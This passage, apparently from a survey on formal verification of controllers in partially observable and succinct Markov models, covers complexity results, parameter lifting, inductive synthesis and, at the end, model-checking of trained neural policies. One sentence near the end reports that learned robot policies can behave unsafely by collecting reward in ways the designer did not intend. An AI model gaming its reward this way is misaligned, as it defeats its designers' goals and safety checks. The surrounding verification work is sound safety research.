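Listing all the finite controllers also works when the requirement is to stay safe forever, but the argument about step 400 doesn't show this. A policy that has avoided the bad states for 400 steps may still reach one later, so cutting it off leaves open what the controller should do next. The listing works because, as *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) states, if some policy avoids the bad states forever with probability strictly above a threshold, some finite controller does too.

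One step in the proof, as printed, looks wrong. The step is that a run that stays safe forever will, with probability 1, reach a point from which the agent can be certain of staying safe. For example, suppose an agent stands on ice that is equally likely to be solid or thin. The two look the same, but thin ice breaks with probability 1/2 at every step. The agent stays safe forever with probability 1/2. While the ice holds, the agent grows more confident that it is solid, but can never rule out that it is thin.

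The theorem also follows, without that step, from a result of Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, who prove that finite controllers can get arbitrarily close to the best possible long-run average reward. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step before it reaches a bad state and 0 for each step afterwards. Its long-run average is 1 if it stays safe forever and 0 otherwise, so the expected average is the probability of staying safe forever. If some policy stays safe with probability 0.96 and the threshold is 0.95, a finite controller within 0.005 of the best value stays safe with probability at least 0.955, so it also passes.

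Both results need a strict threshold. If the best possible probability is exactly 0.95 and the requirement is "at least 0.95", finite controllers may approach 0.95 without reaching it.

For some other requirements, no finite controller comes close to what unlimited memory allows. Suppose a robot has to keep crossing a road forever. While it waits, the road clears with probability 1/2 at each step and then stays clear until the robot has crossed. The robot cannot see the road, and crossing before it clears is fatal. If the robot waits 10 steps before the first crossing, 11 before the second and so on, its total risk is at most 1/2¹⁰ + 1/2¹¹ + …, or 1/512. It therefore keeps crossing forever with probability above 0.998.

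This policy has to count without bound, so no finite controller can carry it out. A finite controller that keeps crossing takes at least some fixed risk each time, so it eventually dies with probability 1. Searching through a list of finite controllers would therefore never find a good one.

If the designer accepts only finite controllers and asks only whether the robot has any chance of crossing forever, the question becomes decidable. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol prove that it is EXPTIME-complete, because if any finite controller works, then one with at most 2^(6|S|) memory states does too, where |S| is the number of states in the model. For a model with ten states, the limit is about 10¹⁸ memory states. No such limit exists for requirements with a threshold between 0 and 1.

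### Teams with separate observations

When several agents work together and each has its own observations, the existence question gets harder even with a short horizon. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues study teams that share a single reward, with a horizon shorter than the number of states. Each agent chooses its actions from its own history of observations, and agents can exchange observations only if the model gives them actions for doing so.

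For two or more agents, deciding whether a safe policy exists is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have witnesses that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Here the witness is a policy table for each agent. P has been proved different from NEXP, though not from PSPACE, so this problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. The result holds even if the agents' combined observations always reveal the state. A single agent with all those observations would face an ordinary MDP, which is solvable in polynomial time.

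The walk through histories fails for a team because its branches are not independent. A single agent can pick the best action for one history without affecting any other. In a team, the first agent has to act the same way whatever the second has seen, so one choice affects many branches.

Bernstein and colleagues prove hardness with a tiling problem. The task is to cover an n × n board with tiles, following rules about which types may lie next to each other. Since n is written in digits, a short input can describe a board with a billion squares on each side.

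Each agent learns the position of one of two randomly drawn squares and must name the tile there without communicating with the other agent. If both have the same square, they must name the same tile, and if their squares are neighbours, the two tiles must fit together. An agent given the top-left square must name a prescribed tile. The agents can avoid every penalty only if their answers come from a single tiling of the whole board that follows all the rules.

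Storing both squares would take too many states, so the model stores only one bit of each location and has the agents repeat their locations at the end, bit by bit. An agent is penalised if it gets the stored bit wrong, and because it doesn't know which bit that is, it has to repeat them all correctly. The lamp example uses the same trick. While the agents repeat the bits, the model can compute whether the two squares are the same or neighbours without storing both.

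Some boards have tilings that are easy to describe. If neighbouring tiles must have different colours, both agents can add their row and column numbers and say "black" if the sum is even. Each agent's policy would be enormous written out as a table, but the rule is short. If each agent has a small controller, the team is also easy to check, because its chain is small.

For teams, deciding whether a good joint policy exists appears to be harder than checking a given one, even when running time is measured against the length of the policy tables. An algorithm that decided this in time polynomial in that length would run in exponential time, so NEXP would equal EXPTIME. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ.

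## Programs that search for safe controllers

No algorithm can decide in general whether a safe policy with unlimited memory exists, so programs for POMDPs often fix the number of memory states and search among the controllers of that size. Checking one controller is fast, so the programs check many. They differ mainly in how they pick the next candidate and how much they narrow the search after one fails.

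### Treating the controller as unknown numbers

Finding a randomised controller is the same problem as finding parameter values for a Markov chain. Junges and colleagues applied this in their 2017 paper by extending the model checker Storm to turn a POMDP and a memory size into a parametric chain, whose parameters are the controller's undecided probabilities. Any method for finding parameter values can then be used to find a controller.

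Two such methods are particle swarm optimisation and convex optimisation. Particle swarm optimisation scatters candidate controllers at random, checks each one, and moves them all towards the best found. Convex optimisation replaces the equations with a series of simpler problems that a solver can handle. The table gives the results for a small grid world with 17 states and three observations, where the agent must reach a goal at an expected cost of at most 4.15. The best possible cost is about 4.13.

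| Memory states | States in the chain | Parameters | Particle swarm | Convex optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 3 | No controller exists | No controller exists |
| 2 | 183 | 15 | 7.4 s | 11 s |
| 4 | 719 | 63 | Over 30 min | 64 s |
| 8 | 2,845 | 255 | Over 30 min | 700 s |

Any controller with two memory states can be written as one with eight, but searching for one with eight is slower because there are 255 parameters to set instead of 15. The number of states in the model affects the search time much less. Restricting the memory to a counter, which can only stay the same or go up by one, reduces the number of parameters. In a maze benchmark with four memory states, this restriction cut them from 219 to 81, and the particle swarm found a nearly optimal controller in 7 seconds instead of 93.

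The paper compares these searches with PRISM-POMDP and SolvePOMDP, which look for the best policy without limiting its memory. SolvePOMDP was much faster on the grid, at 0.4 seconds. On the two largest benchmarks, with 2,729 and 4,885 states, both programs ran out of time or memory, while the parameter searches found memoryless controllers within 25 seconds for at least the easiest threshold.

The success on the larger model means little, though. Junges and colleagues also computed the model's success probability as a function of the parameters, and that function is constant, so the first candidate is as good as any other.

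For models with many parameters, *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, a 2022 survey, recommends alternating between solving linear programs and running ordinary checks. Each linear program comes from replacing every product of unknowns in the chain's equations with a linear approximation near a guess.

For the robot in the two-cell corridor, the success probability is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of moving right. If the guess is p = 0.3, the success probability is 0.21. Suppose the program uses its linear approximation only up to p = 0.4. At p = 0.4, the approximation predicts 0.25, and an exact check of the new controller gives 0.24. This is better than 0.21, so the program continues from p = 0.4. If the check had shown no improvement, the program would have tried a smaller step. Every controller it returns has passed an exact check, so errors in the approximation only slow the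 search.

The survey applies this method to satellite collision avoidance. A satellite can follow any of 36 circular orbits, and at each observation it either stays in its orbit or switches to one at most 250 km away. It must avoid other objects with probability 0.995. The memoryless version of the model has about 6,000 states and a few hundred observations, and the program found a controller in about 20 seconds. With a memory size of five, the model has 288,000 states and thousands of observations, and the search took about five minutes. On average, the path taken by the controller with memory is about half as long as the memoryless controller's. According to the survey, the method can handle tens of thousands of parameters, while particle swarms work poorly with more than about ten.

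### Bounding a whole region of controllers

These searches can find a controller but cannot show that none exists. In principle, a solver for polynomial inequalities can decide exactly whether one exists, but according to the survey, this doesn't scale beyond a few parameters. Parameter lifting, a method from 2016, is usually faster. It takes a region, meaning a lowest and a highest value for each parameter, and computes a bound that holds for every controller in the region.

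It does this by letting a parameter take different values in different states, as long as each value stays within the region. For the robot, this means that p may be different in the two cells. If the requirement is a success probability of at least 0.3, the calculation goes as follows:

| Region for p | Highest chance of "right" in L | Highest chance of "up" in R | Bound on success |
|---|---|---|---|
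| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.3125 |
| 0.4375 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.28125 |

The first bound is useless because it allows the robot to move right with certainty in L and up with certainty in R. In smaller regions, the choices in L and R can contradict each other less. After four halvings the bound is below 0.3, so no controller in the last region meets the requirement. Checking the rest of the range the same way brings the total to 15 checks and proves that no memoryless controller meets the requirement.

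Checking a region is easy once the values in different states are independent. Only the lowest and highest values in each state matter, because every value in between is a weighted average of the two. The region therefore becomes an MDP with two actions per state, which value iteration can solve. Checking one region takes about as much work as deciding whether a safe policy exists for an agent that observes the full state.

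The number of regions is the problem, since halving the range of each of 15 parameters just once gives 32,768 regions. According to the survey, the practical limit is about 15 parameters, unless having the same parameter in several places makes little difference.

The method also never finishes when the threshold is exactly the best achievable value. To prove that the robot cannot succeed with probability above 0.25, the program would have to rule out every region that ends at p = 0.5. A region of width h that ends there has a bound of 0.5 × (0.5 + h), which is above 0.25 however small h is.

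Junges and colleagues used parameter lifting to check how good their controllers were. On a 16-state loading and unloading benchmark, they proved in less than a second that no memoryless controller has an expected cost below 82. With two memory states, the particle swarm found in 9 seconds a controller with an expected cost of at most 10.6. Even an agent that sees the full state cannot do better than about 10.5, so this controller is nearly optimal among policies of any size.

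Other cases remained open, such as whether a memoryless controller can achieve a cost of at most 15 in the maze. The particle swarm found a controller with a cost of 25 in under a second, and parameter lifting proved in 3 seconds that none gets below 10. Neither search found a controller with a cost of at most 15 within half an hour.

### Merging repeated choices

In *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of regions by rewriting the chain first. When a parameter appears several times in a row, their program replaces the sequence with a single step. For the robot, moving right and then up becomes one transition with probability p(1 − p). This probability is between 0 and 0.25 for every p, so one check instead of 15 proves that 0.3 cannot be reached.

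The original method can't use this technique because it only checks the ends of a region, and p(1 − p) is largest in the middle. The new version represents each transition by the full interval of its possible probabilities. It also allows regions where a probability can be exactly 0 or 1, which the original method excludes.

To test the program, the team first used gradient descent, which improves a candidate in small steps, to find good parameter values. The program then had to prove that no values in the region are better than these by more than 0.00001. The table shows some of the results, with and without merging. The regions differ between benchmarks, and some leave out part of the parameters' range.

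| Benchmark | Parameters | Without merging | With merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security protocol (nrp) | 100 | Out of memory | 1 s, 1 region |
| Refuelling (refuel) | 18 | 256 s, 2,288,977 regions | 0.02 s, 1 region |
| Unreliable circuit (nand) | 2 | 2 s, 289 regions | 519 s, 69 regions |
| Maze (maze2) | 15 | Out of memory | Out of memory |

Merging never increased the number of regions, but the merged transitions can be long polynomials that take time to compute, as in the circuit. Merging did not help with the maze. Without merging, the new version takes about 1.4 times as long as the original on problems that both can solve.

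The maze, a model with about 50 states, also shows roughly how much longer a proof takes than a check. With a margin of 0.0001 instead of 0.00001, the program succeeds in 719 seconds using 5.9 million regions, or about 0.12 milliseconds per region. A single controller is a region with only one point, so checking it should take no longer than that. The proof about all controllers in the region therefore took millions of times as long as checking one of them.

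The gap is much smaller in a power-management benchmark with 16 yes-or-no design choices and two unknown probabilities. The program proved a bound for all 65,536 designs in 0.62 seconds, while checking them one by one took 698.51 seconds, or about 0.011 seconds each. Covering every design therefore took as long as checking about 58 of them. The program divided the problem into 128 regions, and in 90 of these a single check settled several designs at once. (Each design here stands for a range of probabilities, so checking one is itself more work than checking a single Markov chain.)

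### Learning from a failed candidate

In *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022) search for deterministic controllers using a method from program synthesis. Software generates a program, tests it against a specification and uses any failure to improve the next one.

One example is a maze with ten cells and a target. The agent starts in a random place and has to reach the target in as few steps as possible on average. Each move fails with probability 0.1, leaving the agent where it was. There are six observations and four actions, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 memoryless controllers.

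The program starts with all memoryless controllers as one family. As in the case-by-case proofs for controllers with bounded memory, it computes a bound as if the agent saw its exact cell, and splits any family the bound doesn't rule out. If the solution that gives the bound chooses the same action in all cells that look alike, it is a valid controller and the search ends.

In the maze, the solution moves right in one cell and left in another that gives the same observation. The program then splits the family into controllers that move right on this observation, those that move left, and those that do neither. When several observations have such conflicts, it splits on the one that seems to matter most, judging by how often the agent faces the choice and how much the choice affects the result.

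The program can also check individual controllers and generalise from their failures. Suppose the agent starts in a fixed cell, must reach the target with certainty, and may not move left on one of the six observations. In the paper's example, a candidate uses only the table's entries for three observations before it takes the agent to a cell from which the target can't be reached. Every controller with the same three entries fails in the same way. The other three entries include the restricted observation, which has three options, and two observations with four options each, so one failed check rules out 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 controllers.

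To find such a set of entries, the program keeps only part of the failed controller's chain. Wherever the chain leaves this part, the program assumes that the agent does as well from there as the bound allows. If the controller still misses the requirement under this assumption, the entries used in that part are enough to explain the failure. Finding the smallest such part is NP-hard, so the program looks for a reasonably small one.

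No memoryless controller solves the maze, because the agent needs to move both left and right on one observation, and both up and down on another. The program adds a second memory state, but only for the observation with the most important conflict. It also bans "left" in one memory state and "right" in the other, which removes duplicate controllers that differ only in the names of their memory states. None of the remaining controllers works either, so the program adds memory for the other observation. In the third round, it finds a controller that takes about 7.17 steps on average, and adding more memory doesn't improve this result.

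One of the paper's larger benchmarks, a hallway model with 61 states, 23 observations and about five actions per state, has on the order of 10¹⁵ deterministic memoryless controllers. Trying them all at a million checks per second would take decades. The program covered all of them in under a second and found that the best one takes 18.5 steps on average to reach the target. In 156 seconds, it found a controller with three memory states that takes 14.9 steps on average.

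An earlier method that gave the whole problem to an optimisation solver took 900 seconds to find a memoryless controller with 22.2 steps, and 3,345 seconds to find a controller with 14 additional memory states and 15.1 steps. The two versions of the hallway differ slightly, so the step counts are only roughly comparable. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to keeping the check separate, because specialised algorithms solve a chain's equations faster than a general optimisation solver.

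They also compared their program with a method in Storm that approximates the best policy without a memory limit. The Storm method works with the probability of each state given the agent's observations.

| Benchmark | States | Aim | Storm's best result | Inductive synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with unreliable moves | 17 | High probability | 0.85 in 1,913 s | 0.85 in under 1 s, 0.92 in 874 s |
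| Drone | 1,226 | High probability | 0.79 in under 1 s | 0.79 in 12 s, 0.87 in 120 s |
| Refuelling | 208 | High probability | 0.67 in under 1 s | 0.63 in 2.6 s, 0.67 in 170 s |
| Rock sampling | 6,553 | Low cost | 20 in 230 s | 42 in 3 s |

Inductive synthesis did best on models with few observations. The rock-sampling model has 1,645 observations, and the program found nothing better than a cost of 42 within 30 minutes.

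By default the program relies on bounds for families of controllers and doesn't check individual candidates. Checking candidates helps when the model behind the bounds is much larger than a single controller's chain. In a grid with 900 states, that model was 15 times as large, and the default search found no suitable controller in 30 minutes. A search that combined both techniques found one in 3 seconds, and it was better than Storm's.

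### When the search finds nothing

Failing to find a safe controller does not prove that none exists if the search ran out of time, stopped at a point where no small change helps, or skipped some candidates. By default, the program of Andriushchenko and colleagues searches only controllers that resemble the solution for an agent that sees everything. Where that solution has no conflicts, the program uses its choices and tries no others.

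Without this shortcut, the program failed to find good controllers for the drone models. But the shortcut can miss the best controller. On the grid with unreliable moves, the default search reached 0.92 after adding ten memory states, while a complete search took less time and reached 0.93 after adding nine.

Removing duplicate controllers can also eliminate the best one. The removal is safe the first time the program adds memory, but later removals can interact and cause this loss. This happened in the refuelling benchmark, where the default search reached only 0.63 even after adding eight memory states. A search without this step found a controller with two memory states that achieves 0.67. If the requirement had been 0.65, the default search would have failed even though this controller meets it.

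A complete search that finds no compliant controller, or a bound that rules out all parameter values, proves that no controller of the given kind and size complies. Controllers of other kinds may still comply. For example, a complete search of the two-cell robot's deterministic memoryless controllers would miss the randomized ones.

Proving that no controller of any memory size can meet a requirement takes a bound that doesn't depend on memory, such as the value for an agent that sees the full state. In a larger drone benchmark, Andriushchenko and colleagues found a controller with two added memory states that succeeds with probability 0.97. This equals a known upper bound for all policies, so no controller could meet a requirement of 0.98, however much memory it had.

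## Models described by variables instead of lists of states

Checking a policy takes little computation only relative to the number of states. The largest chain in the previous section had 288,000 states, which a program can easily list. But a model with forty yes-or-no variables, such as "the valve is open" or "the battery is low", has 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 × 10¹². Storing one eight-byte number per state takes almost nine terabytes, and solving the chain's equations with a method that takes N³ steps for N states would take about 10³⁶ steps.

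The description of such a model can still be short. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) gives an example that one sentence can describe completely. There are ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. A flat model of the same system has 1,024 states and needs a probability for each action and each pair of states, which is more than ten million numbers.

A succinct model lists the variables and describes how each action affects them. The sand-castle problem has the variables "moat" and "castle", and Littman and colleagues describe "build" by two rules, applied in order. If there is no castle yet, one appears with probability 0.5 if there is a moat and 0.25 if there isn't. If no castle appears, an existing moat collapses with probability 0.5. If the agent starts with a moat but no castle, the probability of ending up with neither is therefore 0.5 ×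 0.5 = 0.25, as in the flat table.

Given such rules, a program can quickly draw a random next state or compute the probability of a given transition. Adding up the probabilities of all the runs that reach the goal is the slow part.

### Checking a plan when there is nothing to choose

PP (probabilistic polynomial time) is the class of problems that a coin-tossing program can answer correctly with probability above one half in polynomial time. PL is defined the same way, but limits memory instead of time.

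Checking a fixed sequence of actions in a succinct model is in PP. A randomized program simulates one run and answers "yes" if the run reaches the goal. To check whether the plan succeeds with probability above 0.9, the program immediately answers "no" with probability 4/9 and otherwise simulates a run. Its probability of answering "yes" is then 5/9 times the plan's success probability, and this product is above one half exactly when the success probability is above 0.9.

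Goldsmith and colleagues prove that the problem is also PP-hard, using a model with only one action. The model has a start state, a goal, a dead end, and one state for each true-or-false assignment to the variables of a logical formula. The plan is to take the action twice. The first time, the model moves to a random assignment. The second time, it moves to the goal if that assignment makes the formula true and to the dead end if not.

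Take the two-clause formula from the section on bounded memory:

(not x₁ or x₃ or x₄) and (x₁ or not x₂ or x₄)

Of the formula's 16 assignments, 12 make it true, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.75. Listing this model explicitly takes 19 states. With forty variables it would take over a trillion, but the description by variables would still be only about as long as the formula. Deciding whether more than half of a formula's assignments make it true is a standard PP-complete problem called MAJSAT, and any method that can check plans like this one can also solve MAJSAT.

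The agent never makes a choice here, so all the difficulty is in the check. Deciding whether a formula can be made true at all is NP-complete, and we can reduce that question to this check by adding a new variable y to every clause as an alternative. Every assignment in which y is true then satisfies the new formula, and these make up half of all assignments. More than half satisfy it exactly when at least one assignment with y false does too, which means that the original formula is satisfiable. So checking a two-step plan in a succinct model is at least as hard as finding a small deterministic controller in a flat POMDP.

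The hardness depends on the threshold being exact. Ten thousand simulated runs can estimate a success probability to within about 0.01. But if 2³⁹ + 1 of the 2⁴⁰ assignments satisfy the formula, the plan succeeds with probability 1/2 + 1/2⁴⁰, and distinguishing this from 1/2 by simulation takes on the order of 10²⁴ runs.

### Choosing a plan without loops

A loop-free plan is a controller that never returns to an earlier step, so a run takes at most as many actions as the plan has steps. The simplest case is a fixed sequence of actions. By the same argument, checking loop-free plans is PP-complete.

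To decide whether a good plan exists, an algorithm can guess a plan and check it, but the check is a PP problem when variables describe the model. The question is therefore in NP^PP, the class of problems that guess-and-check can solve with a subroutine that answers PP questions instantly. Littman and colleagues prove that the question is NP^PP-complete.

Their proof gives the agent control of some of the formula's variables and leaves the rest to chance. All variables start out false. For each variable under the agent's control there is an action that makes it true. The action "evaluate" then gives the remaining variables random values and tests the formula. If the agent controls x₁ and x₂ in the two-clause formula, it has four plans that matter:

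| Plan | x₁ | x₂ | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | False | False | 1 |
| Set x₂, evaluate | False | True | 0.5 |
| Set x₁, evaluate | True | False | 0.75 |
| Set x₁, set x₂, evaluate | True | True | 0.75 |

An extra variable called "done" makes "evaluate" work only once, since otherwise the agent could repeat it until the random values happened to be good.

The question is ordinary satisfiability, which is NP-complete, if the agent controls every variable, and MAJSAT if it controls none. If the agent controls only some of the variables, the problem combines both difficulties. With forty variables, half of them under the agent's control, there are about a million plans, and the success probability of each depends on about a million random outcomes.

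### Plans that loop

A looping plan can be short and still run for a very long time. Suppose forty variables store a number in binary and the only action adds 1 to it. The plan "keep adding 1" has a single step, but getting from all zeros to all ones takes about a trillion actions. Simulating it at a million actions per second would take almost 13 days.

Goldsmith and colleagues prove that checking looping plans is PSPACE-complete. Their hardness proof needs no randomness. The variables store a computer's entire memory, and the only available action carries out one step of its program. The plan repeats this action and reaches the goal exactly when the program answers "yes". Anyone who could check such plans quickly could therefore also quickly predict the answer of any program that uses a polynomial amount of memory.

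The matching upper bound follows from a result for flat models: a coin-tossing program can check a plan using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. A succinct model with 40 yes/no variables can have 2⁴⁰ states, and the base-2 logarithm of 2⁴⁰ is 40, so the program needs memory polynomial in the number of variables. Any problem that can be solved with coin tosses and polynomial memory can also be solved without the coin tosses, so checking a plan in a succinct model is in PSPACE.

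Compressing the chain's matrix may not make its equations easy to solve. *Processing Succinct Matrices and Vectors* (2014) studies matrices stored as decision diagrams, which merge identical blocks. Looking up an entry and testing whether two such matrices are equal both take polynomial time. But deciding whether the determinant is zero, and so whether a system of linear equations has exactly one solution, is PSPACE-complete.

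Deciding whether a good looping plan exists is also PSPACE-complete if the plan must be no larger than the model's description. It is at least as hard as checking a plan, because the two questions are the same in a model with a single action. It is still in PSPACE because an algorithm can check all the small plans one at a time, reusing the same memory. This may take exponential time, but PSPACE limits only memory.

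### The general pattern

Goldsmith and colleagues summarise these results in the rule that if checking is complete for a class C, then the existence question is typically complete for NP^C, which is NP with a subroutine for C.

| Model and plan | Checking | Existence |
|---|---|---|
| Flat model, fixed sequence | PL-complete | NP-complete |
| Succinct model without randomness, fixed sequence | P-complete | NP-complete |
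| Succinct model, loop-free plan | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Succinct model, looping plan | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

When C is PSPACE, guessing adds no power, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can try every guess. NP^PSPACE therefore equals PSPACE, and the two problems are in the same class. In the loop-free case, most researchers would expect the classes to differ, but nobody has proved that PP and NP^PP do.

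If plans are short and checking one is in C, the existence question is in NP^C, because we can guess a plan and check it. The question isn't always NP^C-hard, so hardness needs a separate proof each time. In a flat MDP, for example, linear programming finds the best policy in polynomial time without guessing.

The rule also doesn't cover policies of unlimited size. For an agent that sees the full state of a succinct model and has no time limit, deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can list all the states and solve the linear program in time polynomial in the number of states, which is exponential in the number of variables. Since P and EXPTIME are proven to differ, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem, whatever the answer to the open questions about NP and PSPACE.

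Littman and colleagues conclude that the question is this hard only because some models need policies larger than any small looping plan. Limiting plan size therefore makes the search easier in succinct models, at least in terms of these classes. In flat models, it raises the difficulty from P-complete to NP-complete.

The difference is larger if the agent cannot see the full state. Finding a small loop-free plan is still NP^PP-complete, because such a plan reacts to only a few distinctions between states anyway. But if the policy may use the entire history, deciding whether a safe one exists is EXPSPACE-complete even for a short horizon, so it can require exponential memory. Without a limit on the horizon, it is undecidable, as it is for flat models.

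Writing an unrestricted policy as a table with 2⁴⁰ entries would make checking look easy again, as it did for full tables of histories, because the table would make up almost all of the input and the model only a tiny part.

### Plans that leave the order open

Partially ordered plans break the rule in succinct models as they do in flat ones. A plan with twenty steps in no fixed order stands for 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, sequences of actions. What it means to check this plan depends on which of the sequences count:

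| Value of the plan | Checking in a succinct model | Existence in a succinct model |
|---|---|---|
| That of its best ordering | NP^PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| That of its worst ordering | coNP^PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| The average over its orderings | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |

Under the optimistic reading, a plan is judged by its best ordering, so checking one plan again means searching through its orderings and is as hard as the existence question.

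Safety requires the pessimistic reading because the agent may use any of the orderings. Checking a plan is then coNP^PP-complete. One bad ordering is enough to show that the plan fails, but confirming that an ordering is bad is still a PP problem. The existence question remains NP^PP-complete because, as in flat models, it is enough to look for a fixed sequence.

Averaging over orderings does not make checking harder in a succinct model. The program that simulates a run can toss a few more coins to pick the ordering, so the problem stays in PP. In flat models, averaging raises the difficulty of checking from PL to PP. Littman and colleagues note that checking the average is therefore equally hard in both kinds of model, even though a succinct model may have exponentially more states.

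### Compressed policies

A policy for 2⁴⁰ states can be a short rule, such as "open the valve if the pressure is high and the pump is off", instead of a table. Liberatore represents policies as Boolean circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates that take the values of the variables as input and produce an action. Some also take the history as input.

For a short horizon, compressing the policy into a circuit doesn't change the difficulty of either question. Checking is PP-complete, because simulating a run only requires the circuit's output in the states the run visits. Deciding whether a good circuit of a given size exists is NP^PP-complete if the input gives the size limit in unary.

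Some optimal policies probably have no small circuit. Liberatore's proof uses a model in which random actions first write a logical formula with n variables into the state. The agent then declares the formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and coin tosses pick a truth assignment. Declaring it unsatisfiable earns a reward of 2. Declaring it satisfiable earns 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the random assignment makes the formula true and 1 if it doesn't.

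Suppose a formula has ten variables and exactly one of the 1,024 assignments makes it true. Declaring it satisfiable then earns (2,048 + 1,023)/1,024, or about 3, on average. If no assignment makes it true, the declaration earns 1. The best policy therefore declares "satisfiable" exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a small circuit for this policy would solve the satisfiability problem for every formula of that size. If such circuits always existed, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever larger classes of problems that starts with P and NP, would collapse to its second level, which most researchers don't expect.

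This proof alone means little for a requirement with a threshold. With ten variables, the model generates 8,000 random clauses, and a given assignment satisfies all of them with probability (7/8)⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶⁴. Nearly every formula is unsatisfiable, so an agent that always declares "unsatisfiable" needs only a trivial circuit and falls short of the best policy by less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

Liberatore also gives a proof that doesn't use this model, based on the same guess-and-check argument used against short programs for agents with unlimited memory. Deciding whether a policy of any size meets a given threshold is PSPACE-hard for a short horizon, so if a short circuit were always enough, PSPACE would be contained in NP^PP, which is also unlikely. This proof doesn't show how far the best short circuit falls below the optimum. Liberatore reports that Allender and colleagues settled that question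 in 2002 with a proof that also covers approximately optimal policies.

One can also compress the table of values, which gives the expected reward from each state at each time, instead of the policy. If every action has few enough possible outcomes to list, deciding whether some policy really earns the values in a compressed table is coNP-complete. This is probably easier than checking a compressed policy, because a single state where no action gives the values listed is enough to prove that the table is wrong, whereas checking a policy requires adding up exponentially many runs.

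Deciding whether a small correct table with a high enough value exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Σ₂ᵖ is NP with a subroutine for coNP, so the general pattern holds here too. Σ₂ᵖ lies inside NP^PP, but unless the two classes are equal, some short policies have no short table of values, so this easier search through tables would miss them.

### Horizons written in digits

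Even a flat model can require a very long calculation if the input gives the horizon in digits, because a few digits can encode many steps. Balaji and colleagues proved that finding an optimal policy is then EXPTIME-complete, even for a fully observed MDP. Many papers avoid this by writing the horizon in unary, which Bovy and colleagues describe as the standard convention.

Checking a fixed policy is probably much easier. If the policy is memoryless or has a small controller, squaring its chain's matrix thirty times covers 2³⁰ steps, or about a billion. The obstacle is that the numbers can become very long. If a robot survives each step with probability 1/2, it survives all 2³⁰ steps with probability (1/2)^(2³⁰), and writing out that fraction takes over a billion binary digits.

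One can compare such a number with a threshold by leaving it as a list of instructions for calculating it. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, ends in a positive number. Once the probabilities are scaled to whole numbers, repeated squaring is a list of this kind, so checking the policy reduces to PosSLP.

The best known upper bound for PosSLP is the counting hierarchy, which is built from nested PP subroutines and lies inside PSPACE. According to *PosSLP and Sum of Squares* (2024), the only known proof that PosSLP is hard is conditional. If a certain conjecture about polynomials holds, a fast randomised algorithm for PosSLP would give one for every problem in NP.

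A lower bound is available for a related problem. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, study models in which each transition has a cost and the requirement is to reach a target within a budget, with costs and budget written in digits. For example, a research project may have to stay within its budget with probability at least 0.85. Their results are:

| Model | Checking a chain without choices | Does any policy stay within budget? |
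|---|---|---|
| No state can recur | PP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| States can recur | In PSPACE and at least as hard as PosSLP | EXPTIME-complete |

Even a small chain can be hard to check here. Suppose a project has forty possible expenses, all of different sizes, and each occurs with probability 1/2. A chain of 41 states describes this, but the probability of staying within the budget is the number of subsets of expenses that fit the budget, divided by 2⁴⁰. If the amounts are small, one can keep a table of possible totals, but with twenty-digit amounts the table is far too long.

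A limit on the number of steps is the special case in which every transition has cost 1, so the PSPACE upper bound applies. The hardness results don't automatically carry over, and the exact complexity of checking a policy when the horizon is written in digits remains open.

Evaluating a fixed chain takes only additions and multiplications. The existence question is harder because value iteration also takes the larger of two numbers at every step. Balaji and colleagues explain why this matters for memory. A program can store a huge number as its remainders after division by many small primes. For example, dividing by 3, 5 and 7 turns 10 into (1, 0, 3) and 16 into (1, 1, 2). Adding these entry by entry gives (2, 1, 5), the remainders of 26. Multiplication works the same way, so the program can handle one prime at a time and never needs the whole number.

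But the remainders don't directly show that 16 is larger than 10. For a fixed policy, the program makes this kind of comparison only once, at the end, and an intricate method does so in polynomial memory. Value iteration needs the larger number at every step, and no known method computes it directly and efficiently from remainders.

A rounded answer is enough for most practical requirements. With 1,000 states and thirty decimal digits per entry, the rounding errors roughly double with each squaring, so they are still below 10⁻¹⁷ after thirty squarings. Checking a fixed policy over a billion steps is therefore fast unless its probability of failure is almost exactly at the limit. Rounding also keeps the numbers short in value iteration, but it still needs a billion rounds because squaring has no equivalent when the actions are still to be chosen.

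## A trained neural network checked state by state

A model with forty yes-or-no variables can have a trillion states, but an agent that follows one fixed policy may visit only a few thousand of them. A program that checks the policy can ignore the rest. This helps most when the policy is a neural network, which is hard to analyse in other ways.

Such a network takes the values of the state's variables as input and returns one number for each action. The agent takes the action with the highest number. Reinforcement learning sets the network's weights by letting the agent act many times in a simulated environment and making actions that lead to high rewards more likely. This process searches for a good policy but does not guarantee finding one. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, warn that learned robot policies can behave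 unsafely, for instance because an agent collects its reward in a way the designer did not intend.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool of the same name that connects trained networks to the model checker Storm. The user supplies a network, a requirement and an MDP of the environment written in PRISM's modelling language, which describes states with variables.

### Building the chain from the starting state

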